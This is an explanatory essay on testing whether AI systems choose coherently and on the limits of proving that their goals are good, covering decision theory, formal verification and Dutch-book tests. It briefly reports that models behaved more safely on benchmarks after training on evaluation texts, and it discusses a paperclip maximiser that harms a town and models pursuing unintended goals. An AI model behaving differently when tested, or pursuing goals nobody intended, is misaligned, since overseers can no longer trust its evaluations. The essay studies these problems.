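# Testing whether an AI system is rational, and the limits of proving that its goals are good

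## What is being tested, and what would count as a proof?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Formal verification is a branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a written condition. Researchers have begun to apply both to AI. Some give AI systems choice problems and check the answers for consistency, as economists have long done with human subjects. Others try to prove that a system will stay within stated limits, or that no general method could prove such a thing. Anyone who lets an AI system make decisions has reason to care about its goals, and may take a good result on either kind of check as reassurance about them. How much it should reassure them depends on what the check establishes.

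### Preferences, beliefs and expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses "agent" to mean an entity, usually a person, that can deliberate and act. An agent prefers one option to another if it judges the first to be more desirable. Many economists use "preference" to describe only a pattern of choices, without specifying what explains it. Their usage suits the testing of machines, because a tester can observe a machine's choices without settling whether it makes judgements. An agent also has beliefs, which decision theorists usually represent as probabilities. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers.

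The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates how these fit together with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella leads to the same outcome in any weather, dry but encumbered, which the walker values at 5. Leaving it at home is a gamble: wet, worth 0, if it rains, and dry with free hands, worth 10, if it does not. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

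EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

where A is the option and the sum runs over the possible outcomes o. The umbrella comes to 5. Leaving it comes to 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so an agent that maximises expected utility carries the umbrella.

The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. Suppose the walker minds getting wet less, and values the outcomes at 4 (encumbered), 2 (wet) and 8 (free and dry). The ranking is unchanged, but leaving the umbrella now scores higher than taking it, at 4.4 against 4. Decision theorists use lotteries to measure the gaps in value between outcomes. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer them a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until they find the two options equally attractive. If that happens when the chance is 3/4,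 Bangkok has a value of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

Utility in this sense represents a person's preferences, which need not be selfish or about money, so someone who would rather give to charity than eat lavish dinners has a utility function too. Expected utility is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, the choice of suitable means to given ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four major challenges to it, among them risk aversion and goods that are hard to compare. Different sets of axioms of rational choice lead to different tests.

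### Consistency, goals and goodness

Someone who calls an AI system "rational" or "safe" may be making any of three claims. The first is that its choices are coherent, meaning that a single utility function, probability measure or pair of the two could explain all of them. The second is that it pursues a particular goal, such as helping a hospital's patients recover. The third is that the goal is good.

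A tester can check whether an AI system is coherent using only its answers to a set of choice problems. To show that the system pursues a particular goal, such as patients' recovery, the tester must also rule out other goals that would have produced the same answers. Judging whether the goal is good requires a standard from outside the system.

An agent can be perfectly coherent and have a terrible goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagines an artificial intelligence whose sole final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. Suppose it faces a choice like the walker's. One production plan yields 5 million paperclips for certain, and another yields 10 million with probability 0.4 and otherwise none. If its utility is proportional to the number of clips, it picks the certain 5 million over an expected 4 million, by the same arithmetic that favoured the umbrella. Suppose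 also that the certain plan uses up the steel that a town needs to repair its only bridge. The system's utility function gives the bridge no weight, so the choice stays the same. The system would still pass a test of coherence, because its preferences contain no cycles, its probabilities add up to 1, and no trader could lead it through a series of swaps that left it with fewer clips for certain.

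Bostrom generalises the example into what he calls the orthogonality thesis: more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The thesis is about what is possible, so it leaves open which goals real systems are likely to have. It also depends on a thin notion of intelligence, roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Some philosophers think rationality requires more. Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about any that will fall on a future Tuesday, and argued that such a preference is irrational in itself. If Parfit is right, a fully rational agent could not have just any goal. But the tests that economists and computer scientists run on AI systems measure intelligence in the thin sense. The economist Isaiah Andrews, who proposes using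 such tests to evaluate and train AI models, writes in *Revealed Rationality* (2026) that a model that passes them all has some well-defined beliefs and utility function, "but both could be terrible".

The word "alignment" causes some confusion because it covers both the claim about goals and the claim about goodness. It means agreement between what a system pursues and a stated target, which may be its developers' intentions or something as broad as human values. A system aligned with its developers has good goals only if the developers do. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) adds that alignment can be tested only if someone fixes the target in advance. For example, if an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, people at the time might reasonably have judged it aligned. If transformers later did grave harm,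 a critic who looked only at consequences could relabel the same act as misaligned. An aligned system can also do damage by accident, and a misaligned one can happen to do none.

### Tests, statistical guarantees and proofs

A simple program that sorts a list of numbers into ascending order illustrates the difference between testing and proving. A tester might run it on 3,000 lists and find every result correct. Strictly, the tester then knows only that it works on those 3,000 lists.

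The tester can say more if the test lists were drawn at random from the same source that will supply the lists in real use. If the routine failed on more than one list in a thousand, 3,000 successes in a row would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. The tester can therefore state, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is at most 0.1 per cent. This statistical guarantee is enough for many purposes, but it still allows up to a million failures in a billion uses. It also no longer holds if the real inputs differ from the test inputs, as they will when somebody is looking for an input that breaks the program. AI systems add a further difficulty, because a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Großmann cites an experiment in which models trained on texts about evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, so their scores may have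 overstated how safe they were.

A proof covers every input, including those nobody has thought of. This matters most when even one failure is unacceptable. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) adopts that standard for alignment, so a single violation on any input means the system is not aligned.

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs because it follows the structure of the program. *Sorting*, a set of University of Maryland course notes, works through insertion sort in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Given an empty list, the program returns an empty list, which is already in order. Given a longer one, it sets the first number aside, sorts the rest, and puts the number back in front of the first element that is at least as large. If the program sorts shorter lists correctly, the rest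 of the list is in order, and putting one number back in the right place keeps it in order. Since the program works for length 0, it also works for length 1, then length 2, and so on for every length. Dafny checks these steps automatically.

### What a proof is about

Such a proof shows that a mathematical description of the program satisfies a specification, a precise condition the program should meet. Either the description or the specification can misrepresent what people care about.

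The Maryland notes specify sorting with two conditions. The output must be in ascending order, and each number must occur as often in the output as in the input. Without the second condition, a program that throws its input away and always returns an empty list would satisfy the specification. Dafny would not catch the omission. *SpecRL* (2026), a paper on generating specifications automatically, points out that Dafny confirms that a program satisfies its specification but does not check whether the specification also allows behaviour that the program could never produce. A better verifier could not close this gap entirely. The textbook chapter *Insertion Sort*, from Software Foundations, tells students that they cannot prove they have the right specification, because what they want begins as an informal idea in their own minds. This hardly matters for sorting, since everyone agrees what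 a sorted list is and two conditions capture it, but nobody has a comparable pair of conditions for "acts in the patients' interest".

The description of the program can be wrong too, even when the specification is right. In *Programming Pearls*, Jon Bentley proved a binary search correct and then tested it. Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle element and discarding the half that cannot contain the item. Some two decades later, Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that the program had a bug, and that his own version in Java's standard library had the same one. To find the middle, both programs added the lowest and highest positions and divided by two. That is correct in ordinary arithmetic, but the computer stored these numbers in a format that stops at 2,147,483,647. If the search has narrowed to positions 1.2 billion to 1.8 billion, the sum should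 be 3 billion, but it wraps round to a negative number, and the program looks for an element at a position that does not exist. The proof had treated the machine's integers as mathematical integers. Nobody noticed for years because the error needs a list of about a billion elements.

Bloch concluded that programmers must test as well as prove. Proofs can also cover production code directly, including the machine's arithmetic. In *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct*, Schmitt and Ulbrich report proving that a quicksort routine shipped with Java is correct. They began after another team found a bug in TimSort, another of Java's sorting routines. They also found that a condition the quicksort's programmers had written into the source code was false.

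A proof about the effects of a system that acts in the world needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of the environment. There is far more to describe than for a sorting routine, which has almost no environment. Großmann gives the example of an AI system that helps a drug company optimise how a protein binds. The work may be harmless according to present knowledge, but it could be dangerous if a pathogen that relies on a similar binding mechanism already exists unnoticed. A proof based on present knowledge would miss that danger.

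### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a procedure that takes a system and a specification and decides whether to certify the system. *Sciduction* (2012), a paper on verification methods, lists its inputs as a model of the system, a model of the environment and a property to check. A verifier is sound if it certifies only systems that have the property when running in that environment, and complete if it certifies every system that does.

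A verifier can easily have one of these properties without the other. One verifier might run each sorting routine on 3,000 random lists and certify those that make no mistakes. It is complete, because a correct routine always passes, but it is not sound. Bloch notes that the overflow bug also affects mergesort, a common sorting method, and a mergesort with that bug would pass as long as the lists were short. Another verifier might certify a program only if its text exactly matches an insertion sort that someone has already proved correct. This one is sound, but it rejects every correct mergesort, so it is not complete. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, since a verifier that rejects every program is also sound.

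When a wrong certificate could lead to deaths, a test should be sound, meaning that it certifies only good systems, even if some good systems then fail to get certified. For programs in general, such failures are unavoidable because whether a program's behaviour has a given property is undecidable, as Gumbau Mezquita stresses in the case of alignment.

### Where a language model keeps its goals

Most of this research concerns language models. A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next fragment. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats. If other software carries out commands in the output, the model can run programs, send messages or place orders. This makes it an agent in the sense of decision theory, at least as far as its choices go.

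The code that does this is mostly multiplication and addition. Models of the same design differ in their parameters, a collection of numbers that often runs to many billions. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers, first so that the model predicts existing text well, and then so that it gives the kind of answer its developers want. For this second stage, according to Großmann, developers usually train the model on human judgements of which answer is better, or write down principles and use them to generate feedback. In each case the model has to extend a finite set of judgements, examples or principles to situations that the training never included. It may extend them wrongly and competently pursue a goal that nobody intended.

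So no line of a language model's code specifies its goal in the way that one line of Bloch's program contained its error. The same code with different parameters could run a courteous assistant or a swindler. Developers may have written a reward function, a rule that scores answers during training, but that records what they rewarded, which is at best a proxy for what they wanted and may differ from what the model came to pursue. The developer has all the parameters and knows the arithmetic exactly, so a mathematician trying to prove that the model's goals are good would have a precise description of the program, but would lack a specification of "good" and an adequate model of the world. A test of coherence requires neither of these, only the model's answers and a definition of rational choice to compare them with.

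## Which definition of rational behaviour should a test use?

To check whether an AI system's choices are coherent, a tester needs precise conditions that the choices must meet. Decision theorists have proposed several sets of conditions, and the same choices can satisfy one set and violate another. Some sets are much easier to check than others, and a few are impossible to check.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

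The best-known set applies when an agent knows the probabilities, as it would in a lottery with published odds. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, proposed it in the 1940s. In the version that appears in Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), there are four axioms, which must hold for all lotteries X, Y and Z:

- Completeness: the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X, or both.
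- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X (and otherwise Z) to the same chance p of Y (and otherwise Z).
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse than Y. Both gambles must give X and Z some chance.

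According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every lottery as the agent does. The function is unique apart from its zero point and unit. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes such an agent as behaving "as if" it were maximising expected utility, since it need not actually calculate expected utility. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) gives a proof in Lean, a program that mechanically checks each step of a proof, so the remaining disputes are about the axioms.

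In the holiday example, the traveller found Bangkok as attractive as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, the favourite, with Amsterdam otherwise. Continuity, together with the other axioms, guarantees that such a probability exists. Independence then lets us substitute that gamble wherever Bangkok is a prize. A coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam is therefore equivalent to a 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, so the traveller should prefer a 0.4 chance of Cardiff to the coin toss. Every other lottery over the three cities reduces in the same way to a single number, the equivalent chance of Cardiff.

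Many people violate independence when they face a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. The first is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. People often take the certain million in the first and the shot at $5 million in the second. If nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies

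u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.89 u($1m), so 0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m),

and the second implies the reverse. No utility function fits both. Two questions are enough to expose the violation, though some people stand by their answers after seeing the algebra, because they value certainty for its own sake. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) lists the Allais paradox among the cases in which maximising expected utility is unintuitive.

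Transitivity is as easy to refute as independence, though it takes three questions instead of two. Completeness and continuity are harder to test. An agent that has to answer every question will appear to have complete preferences whether it has them or not. Continuity, as Andrews points out, has no content for a finite collection of options, because a tester can always suppose that some smaller, untried probability would have changed the answer. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on all four axioms, but the choices alone could have shown violations only of transitivity and independence.

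### Savage's theorem

Most decisions come without stated probabilities. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem that derives the probabilities from the agent's choices. The agent chooses between "acts", each of which assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. For example, leaving the umbrella at home is an act that assigns "wet" to rain and "dry with free hands" to no rain.

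Suppose an agent would rather win £100 if it rains than win £100 if a fair coin lands heads. It is treating rain as more than 50 per cent likely. If it would also rather win £100 on a draw with a 70 per cent chance of success than win £100 if it rains, it is treating rain as less than 70 per cent likely. Finer comparisons narrow the range further. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, exactly one probability measure fits them, along with a utility function. The agent then acts as if it were maximising expected utility using those probabilities.

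Savage's theorem relies on axioms about preferences among all acts, including some that nobody could perform, such as staying dry while walking in the rain without any cover. No tester can observe all of these preferences, so Andrews recommends later theorems that apply to finite sets of choices.

Savage's axioms also rule out a kind of caution that many people think sensible. If one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture, many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. Under Savage's axioms, these preferences imply that red and black each have a probability below one half in the unknown urn, but the two probabilities must add up to 1. Andrews remarks that some might want this aversion to unknown odds in a system that faces genuine uncertainty. Other axiom systems permit it, including one in which the agent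 considers a set of probability measures and judges each option by the measure least favourable to it. The same answers would pass a test based on that system and fail one based on Savage's, so a report that a model is "irrational" means little unless it names the axioms.

### A money pump with prices

The usual argument for obeying these axioms is that an agent that violates them will throw away things it values. Gustafsson illustrates it with an academic in 1955 who holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000 a year. The dean also has contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the better title means only $500 less pay. But C pays $1,000 more than A, which is enough for the academic to prefer C to A.

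The dean offers to replace A with C for $20, and the academic pays. The dean then offers to replace C with B for another $20, and then B with A for $20 more. The academic accepts both offers, and now holds the original contract and has lost $60. The dean can then begin again. Every trade was an improvement by the academic's own preferences, so the fault seems to lie in those preferences.

This argument is about cyclic preferences, but an agent can violate transitivity without having any. For example, a coffee drinker might prefer the taste of three lumps of sugar to one, but be unable to taste the difference between one and two, or between two and three. If taste is all that matters, the drinker is indifferent within each of the last two pairs. If one lump is then free, two cost a penny and three cost twopence, the preferences become a cycle. The drinker still prefers three lumps to one,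 if the difference in taste is worth twopence, but now prefers one to two and two to three, because each pair tastes the same and the cup with less sugar is a penny cheaper. A trader can exploit this cycle. This step assumes that a penny's difference in price always breaks indifference, which is itself a small part of what transitivity requires, so Gustafsson also gives a second derivation without that assumption.

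### Agents that plan ahead

An academic who knows the dean's plans can escape the simple pump. Suppose the dean will offer C in exchange for A, then B for C, both free, and then A for B at $20. The academic can reason backwards from the last step, where they would pay to get A back. Accepting B at the second step therefore means ending up with A less $20, which they like less than C. So the academic takes C, refuses B and pays nothing.

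Gustafsson replies with a money pump that works on agents who reason this way. The dean now asks for $20 at the start and promises to go away if the academic pays. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer to swap A for B, and if the academic refuses again, to swap A for C. Reasoning backwards again, the academic would take C at the last step because they prefer C to A. The second step is therefore a choice between B and C, and the academic would take B. So the first step is a choice between B and A less $20. The academic still prefers A at that price, and pays $20 to keep a contract they could have kept for free by refusing three times. If small changes in money don't alter the preferences, Gustafsson can extend the scheme until the loss exceeds $1 million.

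The academic could also resolve at the outset to refuse every offer. Gustafsson considers six accounts of how such a resolution might work and rejects them all. If the academic keeps the resolution while still preferring C to A, they choose against that preference at the last step. If making the resolution changes the preference, a defender of the resolution has to concede that something was wrong with the old one. If the resolution makes accepting impossible, the academic has used an option that was not part of the original problem.

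These replies depend on the principle that only the options still ahead bear on whether a choice is rational, which Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. The principle is attractive as a rule for a person deliberating, but it is weaker support for a prediction about machines, because an AI system that sticks to its plans keeps its money whether or not its reasons are rational. Gustafsson also does not claim that anyone is likely to meet such a dean. He defends the axioms as requirements of rationality and leaves open whether violating them usually does harm.

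### Incomplete preferences and continuity

Critics of these arguments reject the completeness axiom more often than any other. Someone choosing between an apple and an orange may have no preference but not be indifferent. If they were indifferent, taking a penny off the price of the apple would make them prefer it, but if they find the two fruits hard to compare, they may still have no preference. Gustafsson calls this lack of preference without indifference a preferential gap.

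An agent with gaps in its preferences may have no utility function. *Why Not Subagents?* gives the example of someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If having no preference meant having equal utility, anchovy would have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then have equal utility too, which contradicts the person's preference for pepperoni.

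Gaps in an agent's preferences can also lead to losses. An agent with an apple may swap it for an orange, since it does not prefer the apple. It may then pay a penny to swap the orange for an apple, since it does not prefer the orange to having an apple and one penny less. It ends up with an apple again, but has lost a penny. However, its preferences did not require either trade, and it could have stopped after the first.

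Gustafsson therefore builds a pump that does force the loss. He first argues that a rational agent will not give up a sure option if doing so might leave it with something worse and could not bring it anything better. The agent starts with an apple and faces up to four offers, each made only if it refuses the one before:

1. Pay a penny and keep the apple.
2. Pay twopence and keep the apple.
3. Take an orange for the apple.
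4. Take an orange for the apple and pay a penny.

The agent would accept the third offer, because refusing might lead to the orange minus a penny and could not lead to anything it likes better than the orange. It might therefore accept or refuse the second offer. Refusing the first might end in paying twopence and could not lead to anything better than paying a penny, so the agent pays the penny.

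The philosopher Elliott Thornley answers that an agent can follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. An agent that follows this policy and has refused to pay a penny for its apple will also refuse to pay twopence. If it then refuses the orange, it will also refuse the orange less a penny, and it keeps the apple for free. Thornley shows that if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it knows which offers are coming, the policy never makes it choose against a preference. Petersen proves a related result in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) for an agent that compares whole plans and follows through on one of the acceptable ones. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) concludes from Petersen's work that a rational agent need not be an expected utility maximiser, even in the "as if" sense. Thornley's policy violates Decision-Tree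 Separability because it takes account of offers that are no longer available, so Gustafsson would not count it as rational. For an AI system, that objection matters less than the policy's ability to stop it choosing against its preferences.

Incompleteness has problems of its own. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that if the range of outcomes is rich enough, incomplete preferences that satisfy independence violate another plausible condition, that an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. Suppose an agent has no fixed rate of exchange between apples and oranges, and prefers one lottery to another whenever its expected value is higher at every possible rate. A coin toss between four apples and four oranges gives two of each on average, so the agent prefers it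 to one apple and one orange for certain. Yet it does not prefer four apples to the mixed pair, because some possible rates make apples almost worthless. Nor does it prefer four oranges, because other rates make oranges almost worthless. So the agent violates the condition by preferring the toss to the pair.

A tester who reads every choice as a strict preference will misjudge an agent with gaps in its preferences. Suppose the agent picks a free orange over a free apple one day, and the next day picks an apple that costs a penny over a free orange. It also prefers a free apple to one that costs a penny. Read as strict preferences, these choices form a cycle, but the agent may have chosen arbitrarily both times it chose between the apple and the orange. The tester can look for gaps by adding a small bonus to one option, then to the other, and repeating the choice several times. If the agent's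 choices vary without a bonus and neither bonus makes them consistent, it probably has a gap.

The case for continuity is weaker still. Gustafsson's example of a violation is someone who prefers two candy bars to one but would not accept any risk of sudden death, however small, to get the second. Such a person will pay a fixed sum to remove a risk of death, however close to zero. Gustafsson calls this almost a money pump, since the exploiter does remove some risk in return. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that a safe AI system ought to have preferences of this kind, putting obedience to a shutdown instruction infinitely far above the usefulness of its work and comparing tasks by their usefulness only when obedience is not at stake. A designer who insisted on all four axioms would have to give up that safeguard. A test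 could not detect the safeguard, however, because a very large finite weight on obedience would explain any finite set of choices equally well.

### Thornley's case against coherence theorems

Writers on AI risk have often gone further and cited "coherence theorems" to argue that an agent will pursue dominated strategies unless it behaves as an expected utility maximiser. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. These writers infer that advanced AI systems, which should avoid dominated strategies, will maximise expected utility. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found that none has this conclusion. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage connect axioms to utility functions and do not involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain only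 an agent's probabilities. The complete class theorem, a result in statistics, concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

Critics replied that a theorem about exploitation is easy to state. If an agent can name the price it would pay to move from any possible world to any other, and no series of moves returns it to its starting world with less money, then its preferences are transitive in a certain sense. Thornley accepts this theorem, but it falls well short of showing that the agent maximises expected utility. It does not establish independence or continuity, and it assumes completeness, since an agent that can name a price for every move already has complete preferences. Reaching the stronger conclusion requires further premises, such as Decision-Tree Separability, which a machine may not satisfy. A tester should therefore measure coherence in each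 system, because capability alone does not guarantee it.

### What counts as the same outcome

Even a system that maximises expected utility may not have a goal in any ordinary sense. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, observed that any behaviour maximises some utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that, whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that rates that exact history above all others. The academic who lost $60 by going from A to C to B and back to A, at $20 a time, did as well as possible under a utility function that gives 1 to that history and 0 to every other. A rock likewise maximises a utility function that gives 1 to lying still.

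The trick depends on describing outcomes so finely that no two choices involve the same one. "Contract A" at the beginning and "contract A after paying three times" count as different outcomes, so there is no cycle. For the test to rule out any behaviour, the tester has to list the possible outcomes in advance and require the utility function to depend only on them. If the list contains only contracts and money, no utility function can explain the academic's trades.

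Deciding which outcomes to list as distinct requires judgement. Gustafsson describes someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences look cyclic, but staying at home may count as two different outcomes, because it may feel cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering and not when the alternative is Rome. Gustafsson separates two outcomes only if a rational agent may care about the difference between them. This rule allows a distinction based on cowardice, but not one between getting contract A for $20 and getting it for $20 when it was available free. So a definition of rational preferences already contains a view about which differences are worth caring about.

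The question matters especially for language models, because they often answer differently when the same choice is reworded. If the wording counts as part of the outcome, these answers are not inconsistent. Andrews treats them as violations, which assumes that wording should not matter. That assumption is reasonable for most uses, but the tester should state it before running the test.

Shah's point undermines the inference from coherence to goals, but not other reasons to expect goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* agrees that the argument is technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. *Math for AI safety* notes that developers train AI agents with reinforcement learning, which explicitly builds in an objective by scoring their actions with a numerical reward.

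### Newcomb's problem

Two agents can agree on every outcome, utility and probability and still disagree about what it is rational to do. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time forecast your choice yesterday, and put the $1 million in the opaque box only if they expected you to take that box alone.

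The formula for expected utility in the umbrella example used the probability of an outcome "given" an act. Evidential decision theory reads this as the probability of the outcome once you learn that you have performed the act. If utility is proportional to money, the figures are:

- opaque box alone: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

So an evidential decision theorist takes one box. Causal decision theory counts only what the act causes, and nothing you do now can change whether the money is in the box. If q is the probability that it is there, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × q and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × q + $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever q is, so a causal decision theorist takes both. The two theories disagree even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance, because the evidential calculation favours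 one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent.

Both agents are consistent, and philosophers have not settled which is right. The theorems differ along similar lines, since Savage's is usually applied to cases in which the act has no bearing on which state obtains, while the later Bolker–Jeffrey theorem assigns probabilities to acts themselves and suits the evidential view. Cases in which the two agents disagree are more realistic for software than for people, because anyone with a copy of a program can run it first and see what it does. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* raises a related objection, that expected utility theory usually treats an agent's decisions as uncaused even though the agent is part of its environment.

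A tester can choose one of the two theories, in which case the test measures agreement with that theory. It is usually better to test choices on which both theories give the same advice. They agree when a random draw after the choice determines the payoffs, because the choice then provides no evidence about the draw.

### Agents with limited computation

None of these standards account for the time and computation that thinking takes. *Math for AI safety* calls this a serious drawback of the classical picture, which assumes that agents can update their beliefs exactly and search an exponentially large space of possible futures. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* adds that for an agent with limited resources, maximising expected utility may not be worth the effort.

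The computer scientist Marcus Hutter took the classical picture further in 2000 with AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that can learn to act in any computable environment. AIXI treats each possible environment as a program and initially gives shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit. After each observation, it discards the programs that would have produced something else. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward, taking its later choices into account. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends the definition from rewards to any continuous utility function and proves that an optimal policy still exists. But no computer can run AIXI, because some programs run for ever without producing anything and no algorithm can identify all of them. A tester therefore cannot work out what AIXI would do and compare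 a real system with it.

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a standard that real machines can meet. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), they ask which program does best on a particular machine:

best program = the program l, among all those that machine M can run, with the highest V(l, M, E)

where V is the expected utility that the program achieves in a class of environments E. A bounded optimal chess program may play bad moves, as long as no other program would do better on the same computer with the same clock. Russell and Subramanian found provably optimal designs for simple cases, such as a mail-sorting machine working to deadlines. For larger systems a tester can show that a program falls short by producing a better one, but can seldom show that none exists. There are about 10^30 programs of only 100 bits. The tester also needs to know the utility function and the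 environments beforehand.

Garrabrant and colleagues' *Logical Induction* (2016) deals with beliefs about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory requires an agent to be certain of every logical truth, so the agent should know at once whether the 10^100th decimal digit of π is a 7. A sensible agent that cannot calculate the digit would put the probability at 10 per cent. The paper treats an agent's probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement proves true, and the agent revises its prices every day. The prices are acceptable if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The paper also describes an algorithm that provably meets this condition, though it is much too slow to use.

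Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues apply the idea to decisions in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces an endless series of choices and estimates how much reward each will bring. It must not overestimate its rewards forever. If an efficiently computable rule keeps predicting more reward than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing the rule's recommendations until the results show that its predictions are unreliable. Unlike Savage's theorem, this theory can handle an environment that contains copies of the agent.

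Both standards concern long-run behaviour, so no finite test can show whether a system meets them. An agent could set absurd prices for a million days and still satisfy Garrabrant and colleagues' condition, as long as it improved afterwards. A mathematician can sometimes prove that an algorithm meets such a standard, as these researchers did for algorithms they designed for the purpose, but nobody has a comparable proof for a large language model.

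A more practical approach is to measure how far a system's answers fall short of the best available ones. Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, define a model's irrationality as the gap between the utility of its answers and the utility it would achieve with the best possible setting of its parameters. This ideal resembles bounded optimality and is likewise impractical to calculate, so they use substitutes. For mathematics and programming problems, they assume that the ideal model gets everything right. For conversation, they use a much larger model as the ideal. One model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.492 on a set of conversational prompts, against 0.713 for the larger model. Some of that gap may be irrationality, and some may reflect knowledge that no setting of the smaller model's parameters could hold. The tester must also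 choose a value function first, so the method measures how well a model serves the tester's chosen goal.

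## How can choices and stated probabilities be checked for consistency?

Andrews proposes three tests that, unlike Qian and He's method, don't require a value function. In each, the tester makes up a batch of problems, gives them to the model and checks whether its answers are consistent with one another. The tester doesn't need correct answers or human judges, so each test can easily use thousands of problems.

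Each test uses a representation theorem, which states that behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some objective could explain it. The theorems Andrews chose apply to finite sets of answers, so each test checks everything that its standard of rationality implies for the answers collected. If the answers pass, analysing them further cannot show that the model is irrational by that standard, although new answers might.

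### Stated probabilities

To test a model's beliefs, the tester asks it for the probabilities of events with known logical relations, such as an event and its negation, and treats each probability as the price of a bet. If the model gives rain a probability of 0.6, a trader may buy or sell a bet that pays £1 if it rains for 60p. A Dutch book is a set of such bets on which the model loses money whatever happens. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that no Dutch book exists if and only if some probability measure agrees with all the stated probabilities.

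Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. A trader sells the model a bet on each for 0.3, collecting 0.6 in all, and each bet pays 0.5 if it wins. Exactly one bet will win, so the trader pays out 0.5 and keeps 0.1 either way.

With more events, a computer searches for the best set of bets. Let p(i) be the model's probability for event i, and b(i) the trader's stake on it, which is negative if the trader sells. The trader's profit in outcome j is

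profit(j) = Σ b(i) × (M(i, j) − p(i))

where M(i, j) is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it does not. The computer chooses the stakes that make the lowest of these profits as high as possible, while keeping the total size of the stakes to at most 1. Without that limit, the trader could double any sure profit by doubling the bets. This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of events and outcomes.

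The guaranteed profit also measures how far the model's probabilities are from being coherent. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, show that it equals the smallest adjustment that would make them coherent, where the size of an adjustment is the largest change to any one probability. In the example, the nearest coherent answers are 0.5 and 0.5, each 0.1 away from the model's answer. Testers can use this result to allow for rounding. Rounding to two decimal places changes each answer by at most 0.005, so rounding alone cannot explain a profit above 0.005.

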